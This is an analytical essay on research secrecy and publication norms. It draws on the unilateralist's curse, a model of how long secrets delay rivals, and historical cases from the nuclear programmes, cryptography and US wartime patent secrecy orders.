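When several groups can each publish a result that should be withheld, the chance that at least one does so grows with the number of groups. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each of N groups independently has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, just as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win an auction. One of their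 examples is the magazine *The Progressive*, which published an explanation of how the hydrogen bomb worked. They write that only four governments are thought to have known this, and that each had kept it secret. They don't claim that the magazine was wrong to publish.

The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and consult the same experts will tend to be wrong together, which brings the risk closer to that of a single decision. The groups could also reduce the risk by talking to one another, but a group may have to reveal the dangerous result to discuss it.

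Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should hold a vote, defer to an existing institution or demand stronger evidence before doing so. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines.

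A rule that lets any one member of a project block its release can keep harmless results secret. Conjecture had such a rule for its secret projects. If ten members each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, a harmless result stays secret about 40 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, because many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, including from loyalty and lawsuits. It also argues that lone altruists are at most a minor factor in spreading weapons technology, because the dangers of that technology are widely understood.

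How much this objection matters depends on where a researcher works. In open science, credit goes to those who publish first, so researchers face little pressure to hold back and the curse is a serious concern. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement already faces strong pressure to stay silent. The curse also assumes good intentions. A company that publishes to impress investors may release a result it believes is harmful, so 5 percent could be too low.

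### What publication gives attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe look at a single result and compare how much publication would help people who want to misuse it with how much it would help those trying to stop them. Their framework comes down to six questions:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another?
2. Could they use it, given their skill, money and equipment?
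3. Would defenders have found it, or known of the danger, without publication?
4. How many more people would work on a defense after publication?
5. Is an effective defense possible?
6. Could it spread quickly and cheaply to everyone who needs it?

In theory, publication helps attackers of middling ability most, because the strongest would have found the result themselves and the weakest can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and which attackers fall in it depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who could not afford to train the model. A company can therefore have sound security reasons to publish a paper and withhold the weights, though doing so also suits its business.

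The custom of reporting a software flaw to its maker first and to the public later often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find the flaw themselves, and automatic updates deliver the maker's fix.

The case for publishing a result weakens when there is no quick fix for the harm it could enable. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. A drone can reach an oil facility from many directions, so the facility's owners cannot just block one path. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider what would have happened if uranium enrichment research had been published in the 1960s. Centrifuge designs would have helped countries build bombs but would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

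Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, because misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Software that detects AI-generated text or speech is only a partial defense. Attackers can train their models to evade it, and catching a cloned voice on the telephone might require monitoring everyone's calls. Their conclusion left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and public oversight, which could still outweigh the harm.

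AI is also weakening the case for disclosure in software. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had nearly doubled. If attackers can find flaws more easily, secrecy protects less. But if they can also turn a published fix into an attack within minutes, users have less time to install it. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI plans to let software maintainers decide who learns first about flaws its AI finds, which keeps the early warning among people who can fix them.

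### A simple model of delay

The delay gained by withholding a result depends on how many others are looking for it. As an illustration, suppose n rival groups are each working toward the result, and each has the same constant rate of finding it, r times per year. Together they find it at a rate of n × r, so the first rediscovery comes after 1/(n × r) years on average. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is e^(−nrt).

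If r is 0.2, a single rival would take five years on average:

| Rival groups | Average time to first rediscovery | Chance the secret outlasts a one-month fix | Chance it outlasts a two-year fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 98% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 year | 92% | 14% |
| 20 | 3 months | 72% | Less than 0.1% |

Even with twenty rivals, secrecy will probably last long enough for a one-month software fix, but it is very unlikely to last the two years a society spends changing how banks identify their customers.

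The first rediscovery matters only if the group that makes it misuses or publishes the result. Suppose only one of the twenty groups would misuse it. If the other nineteen always publish, the dangerous group gets the result after three months on average. If each of the nineteen has only a 5 percent chance of publishing, the average rises to about two and a half years. A shared norm of restraint can therefore matter far more than one group's decision. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish, and to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

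The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Leaks.** If a secret leaks on average once every two years, the average delay with five rivals falls from a year to eight months. Bostrom suggested in 2011 that leaks may speed up as the leader's advantage grows. A military power might be unable to hide more than about one generation of weapons, so faster research would only push both sides toward more destructive ones.
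- **Tacit knowledge.** Some skills come only from practice or from colleagues. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that spies can pass on this kind of knowledge, but with more difficulty, so a stolen document may be worth less than it seems. A rival may also be waiting for something else, such as enriched uranium, and in that case hiding a design delays it only if the secret outlasts the wait.
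- **The hint that a thing is possible.** If news of a success doubles every rival's rate, the delay halves. Rivals may stop pursuing alternatives that don't work, even if they learn nothing about the method.
- **Lost criticism.** Secrecy keeps out people who might have found an error or a defense. A fix that would take one month in public could take six in private, and the secret would have to last that much longer.

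The groups' chances of reaching a result are also unlikely to be independent of each other or constant over time. AI researchers build on the same papers and get access to better computers at about the same time, so several groups may reach a result within weeks of each other after years in which none could.

### Bostrom on openness in AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what would happen if AI developers promptly released their code and freely published their ideas. The leading companies were fairly open at the time. He thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments, so people running a major AI company knew the argument.

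He thought openness would mostly do good in the near term, because more people could use existing methods cheaply. Its effect on the speed of later research was less clear. Companies may invest less if they cannot profit from secrets, but they also waste less effort repeating one another's work.

His main worry, like Scott Alexander's in *Should AI Be Open?*, was the final stage of a race to build AI more capable than people. If every group has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more groups end up near the front. If a safety method takes six months to add to a finished system, or makes the system a hundred times slower, only a developer with a long lead could easily use it.

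In the delay model, the chance that a withheld method stays exclusive for six months is about 61 percent with five rivals and about 14 percent with twenty. These figures are only a rough guide, because a real lead depends on many methods and on computing power, but secrecy is more likely to allow a pause when few others could make the same discovery.

Bostrom also saw a safety benefit in openness. Developers get constant feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety, and outsiders can correct them. He therefore favored openness about safety methods and a project's goals, while openness about algorithms and code worried him most near the end of the race to advanced AI. A developer could start open and close later, but then its early openness would not guarantee that it would share the benefits of advanced AI.

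Critics have raised several objections, and Bostrom took most seriously the one that secrecy concentrates power. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) thought this common fear was justified. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restraint could give a few wealthy groups and countries disproportionate control over AI. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but he thought a world with many powerful AI developers might be unable to coordinate against catastrophe. Whether he was right depends partly on which danger is greater.

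Secrecy can also start a race by mistake. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model states competing over a dangerous military technology. In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and at first told nobody. He changed his mind because he feared a German bomb, and later concluded that he had overestimated the threat. The risk of a mistaken race is a reason to reveal how capable a system is, which a company can do without explaining how it built the system.

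A long lead may not make everyone careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker rival avoids a risky technology until it catches up. That supports Bostrom's concern about sharing. But a capable and very hostile rival may take the risk while it is still behind. *The IAEA Solution* suggests that the leader share some discoveries in return for the rival giving up a dangerous line of research.

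Secrecy may be a result of racing as well as a way to manage it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. A company that hides its methods because it is racing has no obvious reason to use its lead to pause.

### What the evidence should show if secrecy works

If withholding results slows their spread, the historical and statistical record should show several things:

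- Withheld results should take longer to reach other groups than similar published results do. A gap alone proves little, because even published methods take time to adopt.
- The gap should shrink as more groups become able to make the discovery, and after a public demonstration that the thing is possible.
- Groups of middling ability should fall furthest behind, while the strongest rivals lose little time.
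- Rivals' own records should show them working on problems that someone else had already solved in secret, or following approaches that a withheld paper would have ruled out.

Even if secrecy delays others from reaching a result, it reduces harm only if defenders use the extra time or the danger passes before the delay ends, as when a war ends before an enemy finishes its bomb.

Three biases complicate these tests. People tend to hide the results they consider most valuable, which rivals are also likely to pursue hardest, so the gap before rediscovery may be short even when secrecy helps. Secrets that nobody has yet rediscovered or leaked are missing from the record, which makes secrecy look less effective than it is. A rival who finds a withheld result may also hide it, so the first public rediscovery can come years after the first actual one.

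## Historical cases: did secrecy delay rivals?

A rival's own papers are the best evidence of whether secrecy delayed it, but they seldom become public. Germany's wartime uranium project is an exception, because an American mission collected 394 of the project's reports after the war. Historians can compare these reports with what American physicists were withholding at the time.

### Germany and graphite

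The best-known result that American physicists withheld in 1940 was Fermi and Anderson's finding that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured absorption in graphite from Siemens and got a much higher value. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project concentrated on heavy water and never obtained enough to run a reactor.

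The usual view is that silence kept Germany on the wrong path. Quist thinks the German effort might have gone very differently if its scientists had learned the American result. The silence may also have affected allies. Weart notes that Soviet physicists did not at first take carbon seriously, and that the French team, which escaped to England in 1940, led the British toward heavy water. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, blamed Bothe, saying in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment.

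*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated Bothe's experiment with modern data and found that air gaps made no noticeable difference. Bothe used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, but so did Fermi. The main problem was Bothe's graphite, which contained traces of boron, a strong neutron absorber, and was less pure than any graphite Fermi's group used.

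German physicists discovered without American help that boron was contaminating their graphite. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, reported it in April 1941, three months after Bothe's measurement. In February 1942 an Army review acknowledged the impurity but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, a fuel residue that German steelmakers also needed and could not get enough of. Imports of American petroleum coke, the purest kind, had stopped in January 1940. The Army wanted only work that would help win the war soon, so it handed the nuclear project to the civilian education ministry.

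Publication probably would not have saved the German reactor. The imports ended about three months before Fermi and Anderson made their measurement, so Germany could not have used the result to buy better coke from America. Heisenberg had also predicted the same low value from theory in 1939. A published measurement would have supported his prediction and might have led Bothe to look for an impurity sooner, but Hanle found one within months and Germany still had no purer graphite.

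The American result was also less solid than it looked. Park and colleagues think Fermi and Anderson almost certainly got their value by mistake, because errors in the method happened to cancel the effect of impurities in their graphite. In January 1941 Fermi ran into the same puzzle as Bothe when the ash of burned graphite contained less boron than he expected. Leo Szilard suspected some of the boron had escaped as vapor, but the manufacturer's physicist dismissed the idea. A month later Szilard thought other moderators looked more promising. American graphite succeeded after physicists found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and the government gave them first claim on the industry's capacity.

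Germany's own secrecy may have done some harm. The Army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding. Park and colleagues calculate that, with it and a better scattering value, Bothe would have reached almost the same figure for pure carbon that the Manhattan Project later used.

The American secret lasted from spring 1940 until August 1945, when Smyth told the public that the Columbia group had favored graphite and uranium. Germany had already surrendered. Publication in 1940 might have kept the Germans interested in graphite a little longer, so Weart's "might conceivably" still holds. But Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that withholding the figure sent the German project down the wrong path looks too strong.

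### What Flerov noticed

Soviet physicists had little contact with Western colleagues after 1937, when Stalin's purges made it dangerous, and foreign journals reached them late. Their nuclear research stopped in 1941, when most of them moved to war work. One of them, Georgy Flerov, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron striking it. According to the physicist Rudolf Peierls's 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project.

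According to the Nuclear Museum, Flerov wrote in 1942 to Stalin and to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. His inference that the missing fission papers pointed to secret work is the clearest case of secrecy drawing attention to what it hides. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so anyone who knew the field and could read the journals could notice the sudden lack of papers on it, even though Gregory Breit's committee still let harmless papers through.

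The effect of Flerov's letter is harder to judge. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter would have been enough by itself. Flerov had inferred that a project existed, but by then Soviet intelligence had a copy of a British committee's report, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross, explaining why the British thought an atomic bomb would work. Officials consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence, and in September 1942 the government ordered research to resume.

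From 1942 to 1945, a lack of resources held the Soviet bomb project back more than a lack of information did. Kurchatov's laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. That September he told Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, that he had been studying 3,000 new pages of foreign material and that the project was badly short of uranium and equipment. Stalin ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima.

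### What the spies saved

Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. Stalin chose to copy the American route because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American one.

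Estimates of the time the intelligence saved the Soviet Union range from nothing to about three years. Holloway judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. A 1994 Federation of American Scientists newsletter gave about two years, citing only "some estimates". *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) puts the saving at about a year. The historian Michael Gordin thinks it an open question whether the intelligence saved the Soviets any time, though he is sure it spared them much uncertainty.

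Some of these people had a stake in the answer. Kovalchuk and colleagues work at the institute that Kurchatov founded. Yuli Khariton, who with Smirnov rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence was responsible for the bomb in *The Khariton version*, had been Kurchatov's deputy. Former intelligence officers had reason to exaggerate the role of intelligence. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Russians were also arguing about whether their country could do original science or had to catch up by borrowing from the West. Holloway had no such stake and had worked through the Russian documents, so his estimate deserves the most weight, but it is still a judgment.

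Estimates of the time saved are uncertain mainly because Soviet scientists repeated so much of the work. Khariton's team could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, and Beria feared that the British material was disinformation. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, therefore thinks it is very hard to put a number on the time saved. Gordin is doubtful for the same reason. But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and Kurchatov, who saw the material, told a Communist Party official that it had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (Carnegie Corporation, 1995).

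American forecasts are another rough check, since the forecasters did not know about the spies. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that other countries would need about five years, or until 1951, to build a bomb. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton said the Soviets needed at least four more years, and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. The 1946 forecast agrees with Holloway's estimate, but this is only weak support because the forecasters may have misjudged how hard Stalin would push.

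Plutonium supply also limited how much time a stolen design could save. Fuchs had described the bomb in detail by June 1945, but the first Soviet plutonium-producing reactor did not start until June 1948. Soviet physicists could have used some of those three years to work out their own design. The intelligence may have helped more by showing them which material to make. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and the poorer Soviet ore was better suited to making plutonium than to separating uranium-235. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the leak of the design therefore weakened the Allies' control of materials.

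### What the Smyth Report saved

The Smyth Report also helped the Soviet project. Kurchatov could not share the stolen documents with most of his colleagues, but anyone could read the report. Gordin describes it as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers the project recruited.

Groves allowed the Smyth Report to be published because he thought the valuable secrets were the technical details it left out. His critics thought that even a general outline of what had worked would save a rival time, and Gordin finds them more right than wrong. No historian has convincingly separated the time saved by the report from the time saved by spies, because Soviet scientists used each to interpret and check the other.

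Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. According to Wellerstein, Groves thought secrecy could still make a bomb more expensive for other countries and buy time, but not keep them from ever getting one. If Holloway is right, the leaks shortened the American monopoly on the bomb by two or three years, when it might otherwise have lasted six or seven.

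### The hydrogen bomb

Stolen information can also mislead. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which the Americans later found would not work. Soviet scientists kept trying to build a weapon from those ideas until early 1954, according to documents that the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov found and Holloway discusses. In 1952, the physicist Hans Bethe had told the Atomic Energy Commission that a program based on Fuchs's information would fail as the American one had. Edward Teller feared instead that the early ideas could lead the Soviets to one that worked.

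The Americans found a workable idea for a hydrogen bomb in early 1951, and Soviet scientists reached a similar one in early 1954. By then Fuchs was in prison, and Goncharov found that Soviet designers had learned nothing of interest from the American test of 1952. The gap of about three years is therefore one of the cleaner measures of how long secrecy can keep an idea from a determined rival, though secrecy was not its only cause. Soviet scientists spent part of that time on a different hydrogen bomb, which they tested in 1953, and on the dead end that came from Fuchs. Fuchs had also passed on one element of the eventual idea years earlier, but neither side understood its importance then.

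### Know-how and the gas centrifuge

Weapons designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which documents do not convey. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons scientists for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The scientists described judgment that took years to acquire, largely by working with experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that countries with good information about the American bomb still took years to build their own. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb, from the decision in January 1947 to the first test in October 1952.

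"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because later builders would have to rediscover much of the craft. Britain took longer to build a bomb than the Manhattan Project had, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But that delay has another explanation, since Britain was short of money after the war and had to build its own plants to make plutonium. A better example is Fogbank, a material that the US National Nuclear Security Administration needed in the 2000s to refurbish warheads and that its own plant had made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it delayed the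 refurbishment.

Skill seems to matter less for designing a bomb. In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They never had to build it, so their work, like John Aristotle Phillips's a decade later, showed that outsiders could design a bomb on paper, but not that they could make the materials or a working weapon.

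The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, fits less well with the idea that know-how protects secrets. German and Austrian engineers taken to the Soviet Union after the Second World War developed the modern version there in the early 1950s. One of them, Gernot Zippe, returned to the West in 1956 and reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia. In 1960, worried that other countries would develop centrifuges too, the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their own work on them.

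In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries and found that most had succeeded, often with small teams and little foreign help. He concluded that controls on technology could not be the main reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, and that governments should pay more attention to why countries want them.

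In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor. His network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003. Iran received its first designs in 1987 and began enriching uranium only in 2006, although it had also paused its work under diplomatic pressure.

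Kemp's cases are compatible with Libya's failure because a competent team can develop the necessary skill by building and testing its own machines, while a country that buys drawings and parts may never develop it. Libya's lack of skill was probably a bigger obstacle than the secrecy of the documents, though neither obstacle lasts long for a country with good engineers. However, Kemp's evidence covers only countries that tried, and export controls may have discouraged others from trying.

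### Codes that two groups found

Two cases from cryptography allow a more precise comparison, because researchers found the same results first in secret and then in public. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, showed that public-key cryptography, which needs no key shared in advance, was possible in principle. The agency's mathematicians could not find a practical way to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, worked out a solution in an evening. It was essentially RSA, which the MIT group devised in 1977. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a method much like the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

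GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. If it had published its work, the public would have had the general idea about six years earlier and RSA less than four years earlier. GCHQ gained little from the head start, because the methods were hard to use on 1970s computers and the agency did not adopt them at the time.

Researchers working openly also solved the practical problem faster. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while the MIT group found RSA within about six months of Diffie and Hellman's paper. Cocks found his method in a single evening, which suggests that GCHQ had lacked the right person rather than enough time. Publication put the problem in front of many more mathematicians. But the MIT group worked several years later, with better computers and perhaps a little luck, so this one comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from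 openness.

IBM kept a different discovery secret for much longer. In the early 1970s its researchers designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 they knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. They strengthened their cipher against it without saying why. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing its reasons would have revealed the attack and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries.

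Eli Biham and Adi Shamir made differential cryptanalysis public in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard resisted the attack unusually well and that small changes to its design would have made it much weaker, which suggested that its designers had known about the attack. Until then, academics who could not learn the reasons for the design had suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. Researchers at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, evidently had not known of the attack when they published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, because differential cryptanalysis broke it easily.

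This delay of about sixteen years is the longest among the cases with clear start and end dates. Secrecy was probably not the only cause, since few academics worked on codes in 1974 and the field grew only after public-key cryptography appeared. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another method, linear cryptanalysis, which the American standard resisted less well. Outsiders might have found this weakness sooner if they had known how IBM defended its cipher.

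### The delays side by side

| Result | First holder | Next known holder, or publication | Gap | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite as a moderator | United States, 1940 | Public in the Smyth Report, 1945 | 5 years | Germany had no pure graphite and other priorities |
| Plutonium bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years, with spies' help | Uranium shortage |
| Workable hydrogen bomb idea | United States, 1951 | Soviet Union, 1954 | 3 years | Work on a different Soviet bomb and on failed American ideas |
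| Modern gas centrifuge | Soviet Union, early 1950s | Many countries, from about 1960 | No single figure | Few governments wanted one badly enough |
| Public-key idea | GCHQ, 1970 | Stanford, 1976 | 6 years | Few civilian cryptographers |
| RSA method | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT, 1977 | Under 4 years | The same |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years | The same, until the late 1970s |

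The longest clear gap was in the case of IBM's cipher, the only one where outsiders had no reason to look for the secret result. To them, the cipher looked like a set of unexplained choices. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was possible, and the American test of 1952 showed the same for the hydrogen bomb. The pattern fits the expectation that secrecy lasts longer when rivals get no hint, but the number of people searching also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Stalin could put thousands of people to work on a bomb, while a handful of academics studied ciphers in their spare time.

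### The secrets nobody found

These cases are a biased sample of secrets. GCHQ's work is famous largely because American researchers found the same methods and made them important. By 1997 the agency could claim credit without revealing anything new. IBM explained its design after Biham and Shamir had published the attack. If no outsider had found either method, neither organization would have had much reason to describe it, and historians would not know the secret existed.

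Counting only the secrets that rivals have rediscovered can make the average delay look much too short. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten laboratories each hid a result in 1970. Rivals rediscovered four of the results after 5 years and two more after 20, and nobody has yet found the other four. A historian who knew only about the six rediscoveries would calculate an average delay of 10 years. Including the four secrets that have lasted more than 50 years would raise the average above 26.

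Historians of secrecy can't adjust for the results that governments and companies still hide, because nobody outside can count them. Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, but they can adjust for it because they know how many patients there are.

Rivals who hide their own rediscoveries may bias both cryptography cases in the opposite direction. The NSA has claimed that it knew of public-key cryptography in the 1960s, years before Ellis, but it has published no evidence. If the claim is true, GCHQ only rediscovered it. Similarly, academic cryptographers went sixteen years without differential cryptanalysis, but Soviet codebreakers, whom the NSA presumably worried about more, may have found it much sooner. Their records are mostly still closed.

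## Statistical studies of secrecy and innovation

Historians cannot count secrets that were never revealed, but patent offices keep records of the applications they make secret. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 inventions and lifted it from almost all of them on a single day. Economists can therefore compare thousands of ordinary secret inventions, including forgotten ones, with similar inventions that were not kept secret.

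### The wartime patent secrecy program

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Gross (2022) reconstructed the patent secrecy program from the files of the agencies that ran it. Congress authorized the program in July 1940, reviving a power from the First World War. Patent examiners referred any application that seemed to bear on national defense, and staff from four agencies could review it. If any of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office suspended the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. Inventors could offer their work to the government and hope for payment later, but could not appeal. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison as well as the loss of the patent.

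By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. The wartime rate was far higher in some fields. Among patents filed from 1939 to 1945 that the office eventually granted, 45 percent of those on cryptography and 38 percent of those on radar had been secret.

Officials seldom lifted an order before 1945. All four agencies had to agree, and one official wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". After Japan's defeat, the patent commissioner canceled nearly all the orders at once, effective 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

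Gross identified 8,475 secret applications, about three quarters of the total. He excluded Manhattan Project patents because the mass release did not cover them. The median Manhattan Project patent took almost 12 years to issue. He also found about 19,000 applications that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open.

### Why the mass release helps

A direct comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones about one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year, or about 2.5 extra citations on an average of 4.6. Those totals alone could make secrecy look good for an invention.

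Gross used the date of the release to get around this problem. An application from late 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from spring 1945 was released within months, so the filing date largely determined the length of secrecy, whatever the invention's importance. Secrecy delayed the grant by about two and a half years for patents filed in 1940 and by almost nothing for those filed in 1945. Gross therefore measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same field and year, and compared the gap for early filings with the gap for late ones.

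The method would fail if officials had become choosier during the war, because the later secret patents would then be better inventions. The records suggest that officials became less selective, since reviewers ordered secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they considered in 1941 and about 40 percent in 1945. If so, the harm from long secrecy would be larger than Gross's estimate.

### Firms that left a field

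For his study of firms, Gross used a different comparison. He took firms that had received at least one secrecy order and calculated what share of each firm's wartime applications in a field had become secret. He then checked whether the firm patented in that field again after the war. The table gives the estimated fall in that probability, in percentage points, for a firm whose applications all became secret, relative to one with hardly any secret applications:

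| Period | All firms | Firms without wartime research contracts | Firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| 1951–1955 | 30 | 38 | 65 |
| 1956–1960 | 25 | 26 | 40 |

The effect lasted until at least 1960, 15 years after the orders ended. Firms with government research contracts showed no clear effect. They had a customer for their secret work, while firms without contracts had inventions they could neither patent nor freely discuss. Some firms temporarily stopped patenting.

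The estimates for small firms may be too high. A firm that filed one wartime application and had it made secret counts as fully affected, but a firm that files so rarely might have stopped filing anyway. Gross also cannot be certain that firms invented less, since they may have switched from patents to trade secrets. He thinks this is less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

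Gross also found signs of delayed sales in the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont. He searched five editions for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles, 45 of which had first appeared in secret patents. None of the 45 was in the 1944 catalog and only one was in the 1946 catalog, compared with about a tenth of the other terms. By the mid-1950s the two groups were about equally common. This evidence is weaker than the patent data, because only four or five of the secret terms would have been in each of the 1944 and 1946 catalogs if they had appeared as often as the other terms. In addition, most of the missing terms came from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may not have been able to buy or license those products.

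### Fewer inventions that built on the secret ones

To measure later work, Gross counted citations from patents granted after February 1947, when the Patent Office began printing citations. Examiners chose most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions are closely related but doesn't prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

Among patents from firms and inventors without research contracts, long secrecy reduced citations. Secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited at least once, after adjusting for the difference between open patents from the same years. About 86 percent of all patents in this group were cited at least once, so the relative difference is about 15 percent. The difference came from citations by other inventors, which fits the explanation that secrecy had kept information from outsiders. There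 was no clear change in how often owners cited their own patents. Patents that reviewers had considered and left open did not show this pattern.

Gross found no loss of citations from long secrecy among contractors' patents or in the full sample. Contractors could ask for permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, which may have protected them. Where long secrecy did have an effect, it was on whether a patent received one or two citations. Gross could not detect an effect on the chance of receiving many.

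The loss was temporary. Patents with short secrecy were more likely to attract citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the advantage faded after that. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of later inventions but did not make inventors permanently forget the ideas. He found no clear damage to whole fields, though he had no good comparison group for them. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948 that the end of wartime research could explain.

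### Whether the orders kept inventions out of print

Gross also tested whether the program did what Congress wanted. He collected 1,143 word roots that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and tracked their use in other patents and in books Google has scanned. Until 1945, authors used the words from secret patents no more than other new words, but then their use jumped and stayed high. In books the jump was about 0.4 uses per million words, roughly twice the average frequency of the new words he studied.

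The timing is good evidence that wartime controls kept these subjects out of print. It is less clear how much the patent orders contributed, because the military classified its own work on the same subjects and the end of the war gave authors new reasons to write about radar. The test measures how much people wrote about a subject, and cannot show that the underlying idea was secret. For example, Gross's summary of the study includes the word "fission", which newspapers had discussed in 1939.

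Gross's study therefore finds that the secrecy orders succeeded in restricting information but also did harm, because an order that kept a circuit design from Germany also kept it from a radio manufacturer in Ohio. But the study does not measure whether the orders delayed Germany or Japan in learning anything. Germany developed its own radar, and spies did not depend on American publications.

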